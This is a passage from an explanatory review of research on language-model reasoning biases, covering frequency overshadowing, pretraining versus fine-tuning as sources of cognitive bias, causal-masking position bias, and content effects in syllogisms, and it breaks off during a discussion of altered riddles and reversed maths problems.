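According to Zhang and colleagues, larger models overshadow more because they compress what they learn more efficiently and merge rare patterns into common ones. If so, the problem would get worse as developers build bigger models. But this is the part of their case with the weakest evidence. In the 2024 results on random tokens, average R hardly changed within the Pythia family between 160 million parameters (77.3%) and 1.4 billion (78.4%), then rose to 82.1% at 2.8 billion. The models with averages around 90% were larger but came from other families, so their design or earlier training could account for the difference. Fine-tuning settings also changed with size in the 2025 paper, where the smaller models processed 16 examples at a time and three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters processed one.

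Results from full-scale models mostly point the other way. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. Among 16 models of known size, this formula explained about 60% of the variation in quality:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

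N is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike the overshadowing law, this curve levels off at both ends. The coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in model size helps about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of published works on a topic.

Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion version. The smallest models tended to fall back on common answers. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same famous book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

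Smith and colleagues measured recall rather than competition between two similar patterns, so their results don't directly refute the claim that overshadowing grows with model size. Their study is also observational, and larger models often have better training data, which could explain their better recall. But a model that can recall a rare fact at least has a chance of using it. Liu and colleagues' finding that larger models generally rely less on token frequency is also evidence against the claim. On present evidence, we shouldn't expect overshadowing to grow steadily with scale.

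Larger models still make errors of this kind. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fit both scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The researchers also asked the models about that fact separately for each scientist. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its settings. At its higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 got 300 questions wrong, but for 53% of these it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, GPT-5.2 made no errors.

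These models often had the knowledge and didn't use it, as overshadowing would predict. But every model made errors less often when the incorrect scientist was the more famous of the two. The same version of GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time otherwise, so simple fame was not the cause. Hu and colleagues conclude that specific associations, such as that between a person and an award, pull models toward the wrong answer. Models probably also know more about famous people, which makes those people easier to rule out.

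The study can't show that training frequency created those associations, because the training data are secret. Its mathematical argument doesn't show this either. Hu and colleagues prove that a model will favor a frequent association under certain assumptions, one of which is that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. This is close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact.

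Frequency does not predict every kind of factual error. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that models invent fewer authors for heavily cited papers, with a rank correlation of −0.48 in computer science. But *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. However, that study counted concepts in hospital discharge summaries, where their frequency may differ from that in training data.

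### Which stage of training plants a bias

If frequent patterns suppress rare ones during training, it matters whether this happens in pretraining or later. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated this question for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors that psychologists study in people. One is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects an estimate. To test for it, the researchers asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score meant a bias in the direction psychologists would expect.

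Models that have different biases usually differ in both their pretraining and their fine-tuning. To separate the two, the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, a design they call cross-tuning. They used two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and two collections of instructions with model answers, Tulu 2 and Flan:

| | Fine-tuned on Tulu 2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Original pairing | Swapped |
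| T5 11B | Swapped | Original pairing |

Models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases if that data causes them, while models that share a pretrained model should have similar biases if pretraining does. Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination of pretrained model and fine-tuning data three times with different random seeds, because chance alone changes the scores somewhat.

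Grouping the models by pretrained model separated them better than grouping them by fine-tuning data. The researchers measured this separation with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, while grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, barely above the 0.014 of random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

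A score of 0.104 still means a lot of overlap, so pretraining was the stronger influence but not a dominant one. The biases were mostly invisible before fine-tuning. The pretrained models scored close to zero on one measure of the content effect, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction of their pretrained model. Fine-tuning seems to have brought out a tendency that was already there, which the researchers call a latent bias. They inferred it from later behaviour and didn't observe it directly.

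OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training corpus, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. It also left out reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of how developers train reasoning models. The study therefore supports looking for the source of a bias in the pretrained model, but it doesn't show that corpus imbalance is the source.

### Order effects that do not come from the data

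One well-understood architectural cause of position bias is causal masking. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, causal masking allows each token to draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this restriction favours the beginning of the input, regardless of its content.

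A three-token input is enough to see why. Suppose that every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. The first token sees only itself, the second sees two tokens, and the third sees all three. After one layer, the third token's representation is an equal mixture. In the next layer it mixes representations that are themselves mixtures, and the first token is in all of them. The contributions to the third token change as follows:

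| Attention layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

The theorem also covers unequal attention. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100% and all other shares shrink exponentially. The theorem applies to a simplified network with only attention layers and no information about position. Real models have this information, usually in a form that gives nearby tokens more weight. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, this partly offset the bias toward the beginning.

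In Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons of rivers and buildings, the order of the two names had a stronger effect than fame. Balanced training text would not remove an order effect that comes from causal masking, although the training data can add to it, as MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* notes in its account of the same research. Experimenters can separate the effect of order from that of frequency by asking every question with the names in both orders. Removing the cause of the order effect is harder, and *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) calls practical solutions an open problem.

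### Learning procedures instead of answers

Language models do not seem to reason simply by looking up the nearest familiar answer, though overshadowing could suggest that they do. The best evidence comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines which pretraining documents shaped particular answers from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

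The researchers used influence functions, which estimate from the trained model's weights how the probability of an answer would change if one document were removed and the model retrained. Actually retraining the model for each of millions of documents would take far too much computation. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain, and a mathematical one for the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

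For 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in those documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they did find documents in the sample that contained the results of individual steps, but these documents did not rank among the most influential.

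The influential documents instead tended to show how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included at least one that contained the formula or code that applied it. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. This correlation was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. The models therefore seem to have learned a method from many examples and applied it to new numbers.

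The sample of 2.5 billion tokens was only a small part of the pretraining data, so the most influential documents may have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but can't rule it out. They also ignored the influence of fine-tuning and chose only problem types that the models solved at least 80% of the time. A model might use a general method for these problems and fall back on familiar phrases for harder ones. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* later found that reliance on memorised patterns usually rose when the input was unfamiliar, which would fit this explanation.

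A model that learns procedures instead of memorizing answers can still be biased by imbalanced training data, because some procedures are much more common than others. For example, when a question gives a coat's sale price and asks for the original price, a model may subtract the discount from the sale price because exercises that ask for the sale price are more common.

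## Mistaking a believable conclusion for a valid one

People usually judge a statement by whether it is true, but solving a logic problem means judging whether the statement follows from the premises. A model that judges truth instead will often still be right, because sensible premises tend to lead to true conclusions.

### Validity and truth

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. A valid argument can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, and an invalid argument can have a true conclusion by luck. Researchers usually test the difference with syllogisms, which relate three terms in two premises and a conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

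| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form and differ only in content. The conclusion that whales walk is false, but it follows from the premises. Roses are flowers, but the premises don't establish this, because the same reasoning would imply that mice are insects. A model with a content effect tends to accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales.

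### Two shortcuts in textual inference

In textual inference, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second statement, the hypothesis, follows from it. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) identified two biases in how models do this.

A model shows attestation bias when it labels a conclusion as following from a premise because it has memorized the conclusion as true. For example, a model should infer from "Google bought YouTube" that Google owns YouTube, but a model that has memorized who owns YouTube can give the same answer without using the premise.

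Relative frequency bias means accepting an inference because it goes from a rarer expression to a more common one. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is the more common expression. The reverse inference, which goes from the more common expression to the rarer one, is invalid.

This second rule looks useful because, in ordinary text, general words tend to be more common than specific ones. Anyone who whispers also talks, and people write "talk" more often than "whisper". In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared such pairs of verbs in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found that the general verbs were on average about three times as frequent. In all four collections of inference problems they examined, the hypothesis had more common verbs than the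 premise when it followed from the premise, and less common verbs when it didn't. But the rule has no logical basis. A company that buys a building also purchases it, even though "purchase" is the rarer verb.

McKenna and colleagues tested LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B. To measure attestation, they asked each model separately whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so the hypothesis almost never followed. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from "George Bush was the governor of Texas", but not from "George Bush lived in Texas". The models were about twice as likely to accept such an inference when they had called the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). The researchers checked the random premises by hand and found that about 10% did support the hypothesis,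 so a few of these apparent errors were correct answers.

To measure the frequency bias, the study used word counts from Google's collection of digitised books in place of counts from the models' training data. It also replaced names with labels such as "location X", which left the models with almost nothing to recall from training. With random premises, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept an inference from a rarer expression to a more common one as an inference in the other direction.

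Changing the names in an inference affected GPT-3.5's answers even when the names had no bearing on the logic. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same holds for any other country and food. With the original names, the model recognised 92% of the valid inferences. With randomly chosen rare names it recognised 67%, and with very common ones only 55%. This suggests that the model was using the original names to recall facts, and that familiar names in unfamiliar statements made valid inferences harder for it to recognise.

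The next table shows how well the models separated good inferences from bad ones when each bias favoured the right answer and when it favoured the wrong one. A score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect performance.

| Model | Attestation favours right answer | Attestation favours wrong answer | Frequency favours right answer | Frequency favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
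| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM 540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

Remembered facts had a much larger effect than word frequency. When the researchers replaced the names with labels, the attestation gap shrank in all three models, while the average frequency gap grew from about 10 points to 16. The models apparently relied more on word frequency when they couldn't use memory. But questions where a bias favours the wrong answer may also be harder for other reasons. The random-premise test is better evidence, because it compares inferences that nearly all have the same correct answer.

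LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so fine-tuning can't have caused their biases. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) also traces attestation bias to pretraining, and distinguishes it from quirks that models learn from sets of labelled inference problems. But McKenna and colleagues measured what the models took to be true, not how often a statement occurred in the training data, so their results show that memory interferes with inference but not how often a statement must be repeated before it does.

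Cheng and colleagues found the frequency bias in newer models too. Scores for two Llama 3 models, Mistral 7B and a small DeepSeek model were 8 to 14 points lower when frequency favoured the wrong answer. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on inference problems, scores rose by 1 to 18 points when frequency favoured the right answer, but changed by less than 3 points when it favoured the wrong one. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore on problems where following frequency also gives the right answer.

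### Content effects in logic problems

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave the same logic problems to nearly a thousand people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

In the simplest problems, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Both made few errors, and content had no significant effect on their accuracy.

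Syllogisms were harder, and both groups were clearly biased on them. For example, this argument is invalid: all students read, some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The readers who write essays might not include any students. People often accept the argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors". All the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Like people, most of them were more likely to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid.

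The third problem was the Wason selection task, which psychologists have used since the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3. They do better with a realistic rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, when the cards show drinks and ages. The models also tended to do better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two models.

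This advantage has persisted in some reasoning models. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared arbitrary rules about cards with rules about obligations, such as a nurse's duty to wear gloves when blood is spilled. All nine models did better on the obligations. The larger gpt-oss model got 100% of those right and 70% of the arbitrary ones, while Qwen3 14B got 97.5% and 52.5%. But the two kinds of rule differ in more than familiarity. A nurse without gloves breaks the rule without making it false, so the obligation task is to find rule-breakers, while the card task is to test whether a general statement is true.

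Syllogisms allow a cleaner comparison. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 of them from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had true conclusions ("Some dogs are canines") and half had false ones ("Some dogs are cats"). The researchers measured the content effect like this, where A is accuracy on one kind of argument:

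content effect = ½ × [(A for valid, plausible − A for valid, implausible) + (A for invalid, implausible − A for invalid, plausible)]

A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means that it decides every answer. When Qwen2.5 32B answered directly, its accuracy was:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

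The differences are 39.1 points for valid arguments and 30.5 for invalid ones, which gives a content effect of 0.348. Across ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, content effects ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with a chain of thought. However, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning frequently produced a logical-looking justification for the believable answer.

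Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and reported a much wider range. On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, with a gap of 46.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. But these figures mix the content effect with a general tendency to answer "invalid". The researchers counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. Their totals imply the following numbers of arguments:

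| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and belief agree | 18 | 64 |
| Logic and belief conflict | 58 | 20 |

A program that answered "invalid" every time would score 78% on the first row and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, without considering the content. The Llama model came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of them and had a gap in the opposite direction. Bertolazzi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing valid arguments only with valid ones and invalid arguments only with invalid ones, so a program that always gave the same answer would have a content effect of zero.

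Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the smaller gpt-oss model and GLM-4.6 each got at least 99% of the answers right, which leaves almost no room for a content effect. Plain syllogisms are therefore too easy to show whether the strongest current models have one.

### When the invalid conclusion is a good guess

The invalid argument about roses resembles a common kind of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, in which people propose a hypothesis that would explain an observation. For example, if all the balls from a certain bag are white and these balls are white, they may well have come from that bag. That conclusion doesn't follow deductively, but it would explain their colour.

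In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) turned syllogisms into 216 abductive problems and wrote 216 matching deductive ones. Each abductive problem gave a rule and an observation, and the model had to choose a hypothesis, its negation, or neither. Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 42% of the abductive problems right, compared with 72% of the deductive ones.

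All four models were less accurate when the rule contradicted common sense than when it agreed with it. GPT-4 solved 31 of the 66 problems with a sensible rule and 23 of the 66 with an absurd one. The samples are small. The researchers also classified problems by whether the rule, rather than the conclusion, was believable, so this effect is closely related to the content effect in ordinary syllogisms but not the same.

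GPT-4 also made a larger error unrelated to belief: it never answered "neither", which was correct for half the abductive problems. Its answers matched the solutions to the corresponding deductive problems more often (52%) than the correct abductive ones (42%), so it may have been partly solving the more familiar deductive problems instead. The researchers suggest that training data may contain fewer abductive problems, but they didn't test this, and they used only older models. The errors were partly correctable. With eight worked examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 75% accuracy, which hardly depended on whether the rule was sensible.

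### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined how models represent validity and plausibility internally. They gave the same ten models two tasks. In one, the models judged whether syllogisms were valid, and in the other, they judged whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true. The researchers recorded the model's internal state just before each answer, at every layer, and calculated two vectors:

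validity vector = average state before "valid" − average state before "invalid"

plausibility vector = average state before "true" − average state before "false"

They grouped the states by the model's answer, even when it was wrong, to learn what the model treated as valid or true.

A difference between averages may have no influence on the model's output, so the researchers tested whether these vectors did. They added the validity vector to the model's internal state when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid". This reversed almost every answer when done in late layers of the network, but almost none in early layers. The plausibility vector had the same effect on judgements of truth.

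To measure how much the two vectors overlap, the researchers calculated their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the dot product of the two vectors, |a| and |b| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the two models studied most closely, the similarity ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 in the layers where both vectors were effective. For comparison, the researchers calculated vectors for two other distinctions, harmful versus harmless requests and general versus specific terms. Their similarity to the validity vector was between −0.17 and 0.13.

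Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector while a model judged syllogisms changed its answers about validity, and the validity vector changed its answers about truth. In nine of the ten models, using the other task's vector at the most effective layer reversed more than 75% of the answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it reversed about half.

Models with more similar vectors also had larger content effects. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, each 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. A chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect but left the similarity about the same. Similarity alone therefore can't determine the size of the content effect, and the researchers don't explain how a chain of thought reduces it.

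The method might have produced some of the overlap. If a model already tends to call plausible arguments valid, the states before "valid" will come mostly from plausible arguments, and the validity vector will also reflect plausibility. With a chain of thought, however, the models' answers were nearly all correct and so had little to do with plausibility, and the vectors were still similar. A harder objection is that "valid" and "true" both express approval, and people often use them interchangeably. The vectors may partly represent a general tendency to approve, which the two control distinctions wouldn't necessarily detect.

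The researchers then tried to separate the two concepts. They subtracted the average internal state during the truth task from the average during the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it to the internal state while the model judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5 32B, this reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many errors as before, but they were spread more evenly between plausible and implausible conclusions. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best combination of accuracy and content effect, so the method may work less well on new problems. It also requires access to the model's internal states, so users of closed models can't apply it.

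### What the resemblance to people shows

People also show content effects. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Models may have learned this error from text that people wrote.

Lampinen and colleagues consider it possible that models learn this bias from logical mistakes in human writing, but they also offer another explanation. Most text describes familiar and believable situations, so a model predicts it better by assigning higher probability to believable statements. People may have developed the same habit because they mostly reason about familiar situations. If so, a model could acquire the bias even from text that contains no logical mistakes.

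Bertolazzi and colleagues make a more specific conjecture. Most valid arguments in text also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so a model rarely sees validity and truth come apart. Suppose that a model learns from 1,000 arguments, with these (invented) counts:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 450 | 50 |
| Invalid | 250 | 250 |

In this corpus, 64% of arguments with believable conclusions are valid, compared with 17% of the others. If a model can't work out an argument's form, believability is a good basis for guessing whether the argument is valid. In a balanced test, believability is useless because arguments with believable conclusions are no more likely to be valid than the others.

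This would make the content effect another case of accurate training data misleading a model, but the evidence is indirect. Neither group of researchers changed the training data to see whether the bias changed with it. The experiments on internal states show that models connect validity with plausibility, but not how that connection arose.

The resemblance is also incomplete. In the 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than they rejected valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. The models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested mostly showed the opposite pattern. When the models answered directly, plausibility affected the accuracy of nine of the ten more on valid arguments than on invalid ones. For example, Qwen2.5 7B rejected 81% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions but accepted only 29% of valid arguments with implausible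 ones.

Other human biases don't always carry over either. Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, reviewed tests of models on psychology problems and found that some common human biases were missing. In experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, a fine-tuned OLMo model had a content effect in the opposite direction from people's, although it too had learned from human writing. These differences are evidence against models simply copying human errors, but they don't rule out some copying, since ordinary text doesn't record how people answer logic tests.

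Post-training can also push models away from everyday judgement. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested inferences on which formal logic and ordinary usage disagree. For example, classical logic counts any "if" statement as true when its first part is false, so "2 + 2 is not 5" implies "if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people would reject this inference, but reasoning models almost always accepted ones like it. Conversely, people told they may have cake or fruit conclude that they may have cake, which standard formal systems don't allow.

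The reasoning models were nearly perfect when formal logic and everyday usage agreed. When the two disagreed, models without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgement than the reasoning models did, if they wrote a chain of thought. This was often true even within two pairs of models, each consisting of a reasoning model and an ordinary one built from the same pretrained model. Pretraining can't explain a difference within such a pair, so it must come from what the developers did afterwards.

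## Familiar problems with one detail changed

A traditional riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Sunday, stay for one night and leave on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In a literal version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday is the day after Sunday, but a model trained on the original may still bring up the horse.

This kind of error resembles the content effect, in which a model may misjudge a syllogism because it relies on what it has learned about the world. With an altered riddle, the interference may come from the solution to another question.

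### Riddles without a trick

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues removed the trick from 30 riddles by changing a few words in each. They ran both versions ten times on each of nine models, which produced 5,400 responses. They prompted the models for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. No model ran in thinking mode, so none wrote a long chain of thought before answering.

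The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people, who each attempted three riddles of each kind, got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. These figures count any answer the researchers accepted as logically valid. A stricter count, with one accepted answer per riddle, led to the same conclusion.

The researchers also classified each explanation by whether it relied on a trick or took the question literally. On the altered riddles, 49.7% of the models' responses relied on a trick, compared with 11.6% of people's. Tricks accounted for 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to these riddles.

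The models differed widely. The last column of this table comes from a separate memory test:

| Model | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
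| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, with drops ranging from 10 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 63 for Claude Opus 4.6. Being good at genuine riddles mostly didn't help with the altered ones. The three models that solved the fewest genuine riddles ranked second, third and fourth on the altered ones.

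The comparison with people is limited because most participants apparently hadn't seen the riddles before, and the researchers excluded the eight answers from people who had. The participants therefore had few memorised solutions to mislead them, while the models had many. The result shows that people rarely invent a trick just because a question has the form of a riddle, but not how someone who has known the cowboy riddle since childhood would answer the Monday version.

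### When memory helps and when it misleads

For the memory test, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation by how closely it matched the original. All nine models could recite a well-known riddle about an echo almost exactly, but there were other riddles that no model could recite.

The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. For a model with a 50% chance of solving each, that increase would change the chances to 59% and 43%.

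This is the study's best evidence that memory contributes to the errors. If the models did badly on altered riddles only because they lacked reasoning ability, there would be no obvious reason for better recall of the original to go with more errors. The evidence is still a correlation, since nobody controlled which riddles the models had seen in training. A model can also recall the original riddle and still solve the altered one. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved 86% of the altered ones.

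In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency to persist with a familiar solution after it has stopped fitting the problem. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to apply the term to language models. It used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort a "wall" of 16 clues into four groups of four. The walls contain deliberate red herrings, such as the clues Churchill, Marx and Castro, which misleadingly suggest a group of historical figures.

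GPT-4 solved at most 7 of the 494 test walls, while contestants on the show had solved 285. When the researchers swapped groups between walls at random, which broke up many of the red herrings, GPT-4 solved up to 68. It still failed on 86% of the walls, so the red herrings were only part of the difficulty, and obscure British trivia was probably another. The study is a looser example of the Einstellung effect than an altered riddle is, because the misleading clues are in the puzzle itself and the model doesn't need to have memorised an earlier solution. *MedEinst* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, testing models on cases in which subtle evidence counts against the expected diagnosis.

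### A Monty Hall problem in which switching loses

Unlike riddles, probability puzzles usually leave no room for argument about the right answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal an animal and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. The contestant should switch, because the first choice is wrong two times out of three, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the remaining door.

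Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, wrote a version in which this answer is wrong. Two of the doors hide sheep, and one of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep more than the car. The host can't tell the two sheep apart and opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, picking at random if both unchosen doors hide sheep. The revealed sheep is the ordinary one.

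The calculation depends on how likely the host was to reveal the ordinary sheep in each case:

| Behind the contestant's door | Initial probability | Probability that the host reveals the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, and the first row's product is 1/3. Dividing 1/3 by 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the golden sheep is behind the contestant's own door, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered that the contestant should switch.

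This is a clear case of a familiar solution overriding the stated rules, but it is only one puzzle. In the same study, Avena and colleagues tested eight models, each with and without explicit reasoning, and ran every problem four times. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems. That gap can't be attributed to familiarity, because the two sets contain different problems and the second may just be harder.

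A closer comparison tested models on classic paradoxes and on disguised versions with the same mathematical structure but a new story. The models were nearly perfect on the classics, apart from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group can reverse when the groups are combined. Performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem anyway, so the comparison may understate how much they gain from familiar wording.

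In these disguised problems, a model that recognised the original could safely reuse its solution. The golden sheep puzzle punishes the same habit.

### Turning solved problems around

The riddles and probability puzzles had to be written carefully by hand. *ReverseMath* automates the process for mathematics by inverting existing problems. For example, the original problem might be to find the total number of pencils in 12 boxes of 5, which is 60. The reversed problem is to find how many boxes of 5 are needed to hold 60 pencils.

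An AI model writes each reversed problem, and a second check rejects any problem that has no unique answer or reveals its answer. The study used problems from six existing test sets and sampled ten answers per problem from each of 20 open models.

Reversal had no consistent effect on accuracy. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 56.8% to 37.5%. On the 2025 AIME, the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. Reversing a problem can evidently make it easier, so a change in accuracy is weak evidence about bias.

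A more direct measure is how often a model gives the original answer to the reversed problem:

| Source of the problems | Original answer returned |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 1.4% |
| MATH-500, competition-style problems | 2.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.4% |
| AgentCoMa, mathematics combined with common sense | 0.2% |
| GSM8K, with the original question left in | 5.7% |

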